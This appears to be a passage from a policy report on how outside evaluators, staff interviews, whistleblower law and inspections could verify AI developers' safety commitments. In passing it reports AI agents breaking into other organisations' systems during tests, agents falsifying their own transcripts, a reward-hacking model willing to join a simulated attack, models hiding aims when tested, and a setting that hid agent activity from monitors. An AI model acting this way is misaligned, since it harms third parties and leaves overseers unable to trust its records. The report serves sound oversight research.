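Some agreements have gone further and restricted criticism. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the clause and released former staff from it.

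Shares can discourage staff from speaking even without such a clause, because employees typically earn them over several years and lose the unearned part if the company dismisses them. When a developer's value is rising quickly, that part may be worth far more than a year's salary.

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that stop staff from criticising them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. An outside evaluator could serve as the independent organisation.

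Speaking policies also limit what staff may publish under their own names. Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 and said it had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). Staff who are used to seeking approval for papers may well assume that they also need it for private interviews, even though a rule on publications does not forbid them.

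OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about the company's security. OpenAI's staff therefore had some reason to suspect that the leak allegations in 2026 were a pretext, whatever the facts of the new case.

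### What California's law protects

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under its whistleblower section, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for making a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. A covered employee is someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring people.

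The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and help with weapons of mass destruction.

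The second is that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, which require a large developer to follow its own safety framework and not to mislead the public about whether it does. This matters more for verification, because an employee can report a broken promise without showing that anyone might die. If the developer promised a full safety test in its framework and a colleague cut one short, an engineer could report that.

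Whether the law protects the engineer depends on whom the engineer tells. The table applies if the engineer is a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework.

| Who hears about the shortened test | Does SB 53's whistleblower section protect the engineer? |
|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| A person with authority over the engineer | Yes |
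| Another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Yes |
| A colleague without that authority | No |
| METR, Apollo or another outside evaluator | No |
| A journalist | No |

The law would therefore protect the engineer for giving an account to the attorney general, but not for repeating it to an evaluator. A developer could provide that protection by promising in a contract not to punish staff for truthful answers to an evaluator bound by confidentiality.

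Evaluators have a similar problem. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that legislators removed protection for evaluators from the bill at the last minute. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore stop an evaluator from taking a serious concern to a regulator or even to the developer's board. METR's right to publish its findings about Anthropic comes from its agreement with the company, and an evaluator with a weaker agreement could not fall back on SB 53.

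Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law's definition of a covered employee for leaving out contractors, consultants and company staff whose work does not directly address the risks the law covers. An engineer who runs dangerous-capability tests is probably covered, but one who hears from a colleague that a test was shortened may not be. Luskin also objects that the law should apply before concerns result in disasters, but this goes too far, since an employee may already report a danger before anyone is harmed.

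Ganz and Koch read SB 53 more broadly. They say that any employee can report a violation of it, and that only reports about catastrophic risk itself are limited to employees with the relevant duties. The whistleblower section uses "covered employee" for both kinds of report, so their reading probably depends on California's older whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a breach of state law to the authorities. SB 53 refers to that law and leaves it in place.

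SB 53 gives the employees it covers some strong protections. An employee who sues need only show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from speaking up. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports each quarter with directors, except any director whom a report accuses.

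The law is less clear about what an employee who wins a case would receive. Luskin notes that it provides for lawyers' fees but does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The law also allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would void such agreements. Arbitration could settle a case like the OpenAI dismissals without the public learning what happened.

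It is uncertain whether SB 53 would help the three researchers. They may well be covered employees, and Balesni's talks with an executive and a board member might be protected reports if he described a specific enough danger. His contacts with Greenblatt, and Korbak's with METR, would not be protected. But if a court found that internal warnings had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to produce evidence that it has so far kept private.

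### Whistleblowers and interviewees

A whistleblower has to start alone. For example, an engineer who learns that a safety test was shortened must decide whether this is serious enough to report, work out whether the law covers both the subject and the intended recipient, and then make contact. If the company discovers the contact, it can suspect the engineer of whistleblowing before it knows what they said.

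Many people who would never call an attorney general might answer truthfully in an interview, where they only have to respond to a question. If an evaluator asks everyone on the testing team whether any test ended early, an engineer reveals nothing by attending the interview. The engineer also doesn't have to judge in advance whether a problem amounts to a catastrophic risk.

This advantage disappears if the developer chooses who attends, or if only worried employees volunteer. It is also weaker in small teams. If only four people knew about a test and the evaluator reports that it was cut short, managers can guess who talked. METR's proposal for private interviews would keep managers out of the room, but the evaluator would also have to find a document that proves what an employee said, so that the published finding does not rest on one person's answer.

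Whistleblowing is still necessary, because evaluators visit for limited periods and ask about the subjects they were sent to examine. Zvi points out that none of OpenAI's four November assessments is meant to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. An employee who knows of a breach would have to raise it unprompted.

Staff also need someone competent to report to. In a survey of staff at leading AI developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be more worried than most. The survey also predates November 2026, when the attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate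 safeguards (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). Staff may now think a report to that office is more likely to have consequences.

### How far are AI staff organised?

No recognised union appears to represent research staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. Google employees and contractors have been able to join the Alphabet Workers Union since 2021, but Google does not bargain with it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, largely because of the company's military work. The drive shows that AI researchers will organise over what their employer does with its technology, not only over pay.

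Far more people have signed open letters. In "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help slow the development of the most advanced systems. Wang, one of the 1,386 signatories, guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all staff at those companies. That would imply a combined workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

A letter like this makes it safer to express an opinion, because a company can hardly dismiss a tenth of its researchers. Altman endorsed the idea of pacing in September. But the signatories agreed on a public request, and none of them is responsible for accompanying a colleague to a disciplinary meeting or checking months later whether that colleague is still employed. US labour law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, even without a union, but it may not cover a letter about dangers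 to the public.

Support groups do some of what a union would. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps staff find free legal and technical advice, which an engineer could use to find out whether SB 53 applies before contacting the authorities. Like the community groups that help garment workers, it can listen to staff outside the workplace but has no power to negotiate with their employer.

### Can pay and mobility replace a union?

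AI researchers have protections that garment workers lack. They are highly paid, scarce and often able to find another job quickly, whereas a worker at Hansae who lost a month's wages could not have afforded to resign publicly. METR hired Greenblatt even though OpenAI's investigators had reportedly named him as a suspected leaker. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly after the report on the Hugging Face break-in and warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of the technology wiping out humanity.

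Employees' ability to leave is less useful for verification, because former staff can describe what the company did in the past, if their agreements allow it, but not what it is doing now. If the most worried people are also the most likely to leave, the staff whom evaluators interview will become less worried over time, and the evaluators' findings may become more reassuring without the company becoming any safer.

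Some staff also find it harder than others to change jobs. Researchers on employer-sponsored visas may have only weeks to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, and someone with a reputation for leaking may struggle to get hired by the few companies that build the most advanced models. Contractors and junior staff have less money to fall back on.

A union would also have changed the procedure. In a unionised American workplace, employees can ask for a representative at an interview that might lead to discipline, such as the meetings where OpenAI's security team asked to see the researchers' phones. Union contracts usually require just cause for dismissal and let a neutral arbitrator decide whether the employer had it. Most employees in California have no such contract, and their employers can dismiss them without giving a reason.

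Developers could offer much of this without a union. An agreement with an evaluator could require the company to give written reasons whenever it dismisses someone who has spoken with that evaluator, and let an arbitrator acceptable to both sides examine the confidential evidence. Under such an agreement, OpenAI could have shown it had good grounds without publishing secrets, and its remaining staff would have had a better idea of what they could safely say.

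## Which AI safety commitments can visits and interviews verify?

Even staff who feel free to talk can describe only what they know. An engineer may remember that a safety test ended early but not know whether the board heard about it, whether someone could steal the model, or how the model would behave in untested situations. The evidence an evaluator needs therefore depends on the commitment being verified.

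In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) name three sources of evidence for evaluators who work inside a developer: its computer systems, its staff and its documents. They expect most assessments to need all three, because evaluators can check each against the others.

### Six commitments compared

| Commitment | Interviews | Site visit | Records | Model testing | Most decisive |
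|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran a test before release | Whether anyone shortened or changed it | Little | What ran, when, and on which version | Whether the result holds up | Logs taken directly from the system |
| Managers told the board about a known risk | Who knew, and what they left out | Little | What the board received | Whether the risk is real | Board papers, compared with interviews |
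| Model weights are secure | Shortcuts that staff take | Locks, guards, unattended devices | Who had access and who used it | Nothing | An attempted theft by authorised testers |
| No undeclared training run exists | Work that does not match the declarations | Chips at known sites | How the company used its computing power | Unexplained gains in ability | Complete computing accounts |
| Staff may raise concerns | Whether they dare to | Little | Policies, complaints, dismissals | Nothing | Private interviews |
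| The model is not misaligned | What researchers have seen and what worries them | Little | Behaviour during training and internal use | Misbehaviour, if testers can provoke it | None |

A log is better evidence of a test than anyone's memory, but the model it covers may not be the one released. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer can release something riskier than what it tested by changing a filter, adding a tool or rerouting some users' requests after testing. An evaluator has to confirm that the tested and released versions match. Repeating the test shows whether the result can be reproduced, but not whether the developer had that result when it decided to release the model.

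Records can also have innocent gaps. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because software environments had reset or runs had ended early. An evaluator who finds a similar gap in a test log needs someone to explain it, and can then check the explanation against the reset times. An accurate figure can also mislead. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in.

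Board papers show what directors received, but not what somebody cut from an earlier draft. The person who wrote the draft would know, and the manager who asked for the cut might too. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need to understand how a company produces its documents and the writers' incentives. Developers may resist handing over board minutes because a court could order an evaluator to disclose them. A US court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on its data breach.

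Interviews about the security of model weights mostly reveal how secure staff believe the weights are, though they can also uncover bad habits that no policy mentions, such as shared passwords. Someone has to attack the controls to learn whether they work. For instance, when METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, it found that changing one setting could hide an agent's activity from view, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of the company's systems. An attempted theft can disprove a claim that the weights are secure but cannot prove it, because other attackers might succeed where the testers failed. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) doubts that any company's security would stop a well-resourced state.

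Undeclared training runs are harder to rule out because the evaluator has to account for everything the company's chips did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power used to train a model, and had no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records could help now, but they do not cover chips that a developer runs itself. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

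*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could account for a developer's computing power. The developer registers what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work in a data centre that both sides trust. They then calculate how much computing power remains unexplained. Suppose a developer's chips could have supplied 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, and inspectors can verify 97 million. The remaining three million would be too few for a hidden run that needed ten million, but enough for one that needed two million. The calculation would also miss chips at any site the inspectors didn't know about, though interviews with suppliers and finance staff could help reveal such sites.

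Private interviews are decisive evidence of whether staff feel able to raise concerns, but weaker evidence of whether the company retaliates. To judge retaliation, an evaluator would also want to know whether people who complained fared worse than similar colleagues. Charnock and colleagues also warn that employees may respond to an evaluator's presence by censoring themselves or moving sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator cannot see.

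### Why nobody can vouch for a model's alignment

No number of good test results can prove that a model is aligned, although one clear case of it working against its developers' intentions is enough to prove misalignment. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model which hides an aim whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model that never had the aim.

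This problem also arises in practice. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, which sought to maximise its reward in training. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the model was very willing to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Evaluators can also look inside a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it answers. In one set of experiments that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer it caught. Outside evaluators also rarely have the access that probes require. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to provide it, but they do not think such methods are mature enough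 to settle the question alone.

Interviews can help an evaluator decide what to inspect. An Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training environments was the main defence against reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. An evaluator who hears this can ask for a random sample of those environments and try to cheat in them. Charnock and colleagues also suggest asking researchers whether today's alignment techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months. The answers would be informed forecasts, useful for deciding how fast to proceed, but they would provide little evidence about the model being evaluated.

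Even candid employees cannot report a problem that nobody has noticed. Anthropic has reported that a technical error made rewards depend partly on a model's chain of thought in 8% of training episodes. Before anyone found the error, everyone on the team could have sincerely told an evaluator that rewards did not depend on the model's chain of thought.

A vague claim about alignment becomes easier to check when an evaluator breaks it up. Apollo Research is assessing four narrower claims at OpenAI, which Zvi lists:

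- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

Training data, test results and records of internal use provide direct evidence about these claims, while researchers can mainly provide context. If all four held up, outsiders would have much more reason to trust the model, though it might still misbehave in situations unlike those in the tests or records.

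Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators measure whether a new architecture gives a model more control over the reasoning it writes down. At Anthropic, METR could test the finished model for this, but the model's design is off limits.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs), differ in how long auditors stay, what they can see and whom they can interview:

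| Level | Time | Access | Staff interviews | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and some internal information about it | Key staff, on governance and reporting lines | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, decision records and computing records | Safety, security, policy and product staff, on how the company really makes decisions | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
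| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, training data, and any system, process or decision | All relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the company, for several independent teams | Staff at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion |

Interviews have a different purpose at each level. At AAL-1 they mainly help auditors understand who is responsible for what. At AAL-2 auditors can compare what product staff say with the release checklist, which should be enough to catch careless testing or selectively chosen results. But auditors at this level still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical, so they could easily miss a test that one team in an unsampled area cut short. At AAL-3 auditors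 could interview anyone relevant and follow internal messages about safety as staff write them. AAL-4 adds rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing power.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if developers, governments and donors began investing heavily soon.

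Much of the obstacle is technical. AAL-3 requires detailed accounts of a company's computing, with cryptographic proof of where the data came from, and automated systems that detect changes in a model's behaviour. AAL-4 also needs hardware that can produce proof of what it ran, and inspectors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Auditing would also have to change, because AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors who stay for years, are paid by someone other than the developer, and answer to a body that can inspect the audit.

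Interviews are among the few parts of the higher levels that need no new technology. A developer could let auditors speak privately with all relevant staff now, long before anyone could certify its chips. Interviews alone would not amount to AAL-3. METR's access at Anthropic doesn't either, because METR is barred from seeing model architecture and so lacks full access to the models.

Brundage and colleagues also say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what they were not allowed to see, as financial auditors may. This would give developers a reason to agree to interviews. It would work best alongside Charnock and colleagues' proposed rule that a developer must explain each refusal to the evaluator.

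### Interviews in proposed AI treaties

Governments that distrust each other would need something close to AAL-4 to enforce an agreement on AI, and several proposals would get some of the evidence from staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that international inspectors visit developers, check their code and safety tests, and interview key staff about security concerns. It also notes that an obvious way to evade inspection is to finish the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Scher and Thiergart expected interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim, whereas most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first.

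*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware, and the other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Unlike a whistleblower, an interviewee may reveal a violation by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague.

Under their scheme, a country would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not give a whistleblower away. Employees could also check their employer's declarations there:

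1. The employer loads declarations onto a personal computer, such as its training code or how it divided computing power between projects.
2. Inspectors take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to confirm that they match what the employer declared elsewhere.
3. The employee reads the parts that concern their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
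4. The employee tells the inspectors whether anything is wrong, within limits that both sides have agreed on.

The inspectors know that the employee has read the declarations, but they learn none of the secrets in them. The employer cannot see what is on the screen either, which makes intimidation harder. The employee would still need to answer in private, because the employer could otherwise learn the answer.

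AI developers could borrow this idea for the information they withhold from evaluators. For example, Anthropic could write METR a summary of how a new architecture affects the model's visible reasoning. Engineers who had worked on the architecture could then tell METR privately whether the summary was accurate. METR would learn nothing about the design beyond the summary.

Baker and colleagues are unsure how well any of this would work against a determined government. Such a government could confine a violation to a small group of vetted people, all of whom might be willing to lie. It could also send the wrong employees, or impostors, to interviews. To check for this, inspectors could look up people's publications and social media, and ask questions that someone in that job should be able to answer. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them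 because governments could abuse them.

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more open to lie detection. The 2026 paper lists 28 measures for checking or supporting limits on AI research during an international halt to superintelligence development, including research into better lie detectors. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established that existing polygraph tests are reliable, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. However, an unreliable test could make honest researchers less willing to talk. Scher also suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by inspectors. This could protect the researcher from foreign officials, but it would undermine the interview if the researcher's government had ordered the violation.

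For organisations that inspectors already know about, Scher proposes full-time resident auditors, modelled on the inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident auditors would not have to announce visits, and they would learn the organisation's systems and people well enough to notice when something changed. Charnock and colleagues also favour a continuous presence, but warn that evaluators who spend years among the people they assess may lose their independence. They suggest that the evaluators' colleagues elsewhere review the findings from time to time.

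Scher ranks resident auditors second in priority among 12 measures for such organisations, behind using AI to review all their code. Automated review could protect trade secrets by telling inspectors only about suspected violations, but inspectors would have to make sure that the review covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI. Scher has less faith in signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions. These would be cheap to collect but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

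### When only a few people know

Suppose one in 200 of a developer's staff knows about a secret project, and half of those would tell an interviewer. In the detection model used for factories, interviews with 20 randomly chosen staff would uncover the project only about 5% of the time.

Choosing interviewees by role can make interviews much more likely to reveal a concealed project. Suppose ten of a company's 2,000 staff know about the project, and each would reveal it in half of interviews. An interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 0.25% chance of revealing it. If all ten belong to a team of 25 and the evaluator interviews only that team, the chance rises to 20% per interview. Five interviews would uncover the project about two-thirds of the time, and 20 would do so about 99% of the time.

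However, the evaluator has to find the right team. If the evaluator has a one-in-four chance of picking it, the overall chance of detection with 20 interviews falls to about 25%. An organisation chart may not help if the company drew it up for the evaluator, so the evaluator should also check who has been using the relevant computer systems.

Baker and colleagues list which employees would know about different violations. Researchers and the managers of computing clusters could know about an undeclared run on known chips. A hidden data centre would also involve builders, maintenance staff, electricity and chip suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. Many of them might not realise anything was wrong. An accountant who has never heard of the project may still have paid an electricity bill for a site that appears in no declaration. Asking staff to check declarations turns more of them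 into useful witnesses, because they only have to notice a mismatch.

Even interviews with the right team can miss the project if the people who know about it are too afraid or too loyal to talk. If managers chose the ten people for their discretion and only one in 20 such people would talk, 20 interviews with the right team would uncover the project about a third of the time. Looking for a document or offering people stronger protection would then help the evaluator more than holding more interviews.

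### Fewer human witnesses

Large AI projects have so far involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as data-centre staff.

These numbers could fall as AI agents do more of the work. Scher thinks AI systems would probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement took effect. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as leaders, data-centre workers and supervisors of AI systems. But a supervisor may approve an agent's report on a safety test without ever having seen the test. That supervisor can tell an evaluator what the report contained and how carefully they read it, but not whether the agent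 ran the test properly.

The fewer people who know about a violation, the less likely interviews are to detect it, even if the evaluator interviews all of them. If each person has an independent 50% chance of revealing the violation, the chance of detection is 99.9% with ten people, 75% with two and 50% with one. If only AI agents know, the chance is zero, however many employees the evaluator interviews.

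Agents leave records of their work, which evaluators could read in place of interviews. But some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified their own transcripts, so evaluators would need logs that agents cannot alter. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to train AI systems to report violations and refuse to help with them. A company might remove this training, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses, unless the company had another AI system remove it.

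Scher points out that inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and ethical objections. That might make up for some of the lost testimony. But evaluators have relied on staff to explain gaps in the logs and how a dataset was put together, and fewer staff would be left to ask.

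## Does outside access reach data labellers and content moderators?

Evaluators who interview only a developer's own staff miss a much larger group of people who work on its models. Data labellers write sample conversations, rate a model's answers and try to provoke harmful ones, and developers use the results to train and test their models. Content moderators review posts, images and videos that may break a platform's rules and remove those that do. Many people in both jobs work for outsourcing companies, or vendors, and have little contact with the technology company whose product they work on.

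The same vendor may do both data labelling and content moderation. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). It later gave up moderation but went on labelling AI data for Facebook's parent company, Meta, the Associated Press reported in *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Anthropic also trained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 partly on data from labelling services and paid contractors, according to a company statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

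### Which safety commitments depend on contractors?

The vendor recruits, vets and supervises the workers, while the developer supplies the tasks and access to the model. The vendor may therefore not know which safeguards should be on, and the developer may know almost nothing about the workers using its model.

If a developer promises to keep dangerous knowledge behind filters, it has to apply those filters to contractors as well as to the public. If it promises to keep unreleased models secure, it has to secure the accounts that contractors use. Its claims about how a model behaves also depend partly on contractors' ratings and their attempts to attack the model, and would be weaker if the contractors were careless or badly instructed.

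Anthropic made specific promises about its filters. In May 2025 it introduced classifiers that it said monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic has also said it manually vets users it exempts from the classifiers, looking at whether their organisation is legitimate and how well it protects information.

Outside evaluators have mostly dealt with the developer's own staff. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged METR for eight weeks to investigate cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes terms that cover transcripts and employees but does not mention vendors' workers. The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 does not cover contractors.

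### Eleven months without the filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, neither of Anthropic's promises about the classifiers held for its contractors. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the biological-weapons classifiers had not run during that period on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of only rating fixed answers.

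Vendors had vetted these workers, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. The company acknowledged in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer, whose job is to try to get harmful answers out of a model.

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so the logs showed no sign of a problem. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could check afterwards.

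According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), Anthropic says it discovered the gap after its previous Risk Report, in February. It is unclear what led to the discovery. The Next Web and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, both describe the gap in detail, but neither explains what led Anthropic to discover it.

Investigating a separate incident on the same platforms may have helped expose the wider gap, though neither account connects the two. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. For several weeks, the contractors could reach models outside their assigned work. For about two of those weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without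 the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) may describe the same incident. It reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos. One of them was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's source asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

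### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people typed on the platforms during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmful or legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

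The review is weakest on red-teamers, even though Anthropic thought an attacker could have used such a job. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been concerning, at the 95% confidence level. Reading the rest might not have shown whether any red-teamer was an attacker, because red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous information and an attacker would have typed much the same things as an honest colleague. Checking who the red-teamers were would probably have been more informative.

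Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also disputes that short conversations provide little help, since an attacker may be stuck on only one step. But he agrees with Anthropic on the most important implication, that the company probably has other gaps like this one it does not know about.

Anthropic also raised its February assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February report had not included the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no other developer had published anything comparable as of August, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their contractors' filters were working.

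### Could outsiders have found the gap sooner?

Outsiders had access to Anthropic while the filters were off, but they were examining other things. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026 covered internal AI use, and the part of the February Risk Report that METR later reviewed covered automated research, not biological weapons.

Reviewing the company's report would have been a poor way to find this gap anyway. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. An evaluator with only the February report would have had no reason to ask about platforms that report left out.

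Evaluators with wider access could plausibly have found the gap within days, using any of three checks:

- **List the routes.** They could ask for every route by which people reach the models, and which filters run on each.
- **Test the filters.** They could log in as a contractor and enter a question that the classifiers block for the public.
- **Compare the logs.** They could count how often the classifiers flagged something on each platform. A count of zero would look very odd on a platform where red-teamers were trying to get harmful answers.

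Private interviews would have been less reliable. A contractor might have noticed that the model answered biology questions freely, but most labellers had no reason to ask such questions. A red-teamer who did notice could reasonably have assumed the exemption was deliberate. Interviews with the vendors' recruiters would have been more useful, because they could have shown how little screening took place.

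Nothing suggests that anyone was hiding the gap, so competent internal auditors could have run the same checks. Outsiders might have helped mainly by questioning the assumption that the contractor platforms posed no risk.

An AI developer could require labelling companies to admit inspectors through a clause in their contracts, much as Inditex's code of conduct requires of its suppliers. The comparison with factories fits labelling companies better than it fits a developer's own offices, because the developer is the labelling companies' customer and can take its business elsewhere.

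### The UNI–Teleperformance agreement

Unions have already negotiated access to one of the largest outsourcing companies. On 1 December 2022, the Paris-based company Teleperformance signed a global framework agreement with UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions. The agreement covered 440,000 employees in 88 countries and included commitments on union rights, health and safety, and content moderation (UNI Global Union, 2022). Teleperformance (2022) said work under the agreement would start in Colombia, Poland, Jamaica, El Salvador and Romania.

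Teleperformance was under pressure at the time. Colombia's labour vice-minister had opened an investigation in November 2022 after journalists found evidence that the company's TikTok moderators were doing traumatic work, according to TBIJ's *Teleperformance signs ‘historic agreement’ allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023).

Under a national agreement in Colombia, where Teleperformance had 40,000 workers, unions may talk to people at work about joining and may contact remote workers digitally, according to a joint statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Colombia* (2023). Digital access matters because an organiser who visits an office will not meet people who work from home.

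The Irish agreement recognises the CWU, a communications workers' union, and lets it meet workers in a neutral setting. The company promises to stay neutral about organising and to bargain once 40% of employees have joined. A joint committee monitors compliance, as the CWU's *Global agreement in action* (2025) explains.

These terms help unions reach and recruit workers, but not inspect records or test a client's systems. They might help an evaluator indirectly, since a union with members at a vendor could pass on what those members had noticed.

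There is little evidence of what the agreement has achieved for content moderators. After a year, UNI Global Union reported that more countries were negotiating their own agreements and that a joint working party was looking at health and safety. It also said the agreement was making work safer, especially for moderators, but UNI is a party to the agreement. Nearshore Americas' *Breakdown*, written slightly later, found that the three-year agreement had yet to show its impact. Teleperformance's European works council, which represents employees, backed the company's treatment of moderators in a March 2023 statement (Euronext, 2023), but European representatives are not well placed to judge conditions in Colombia.

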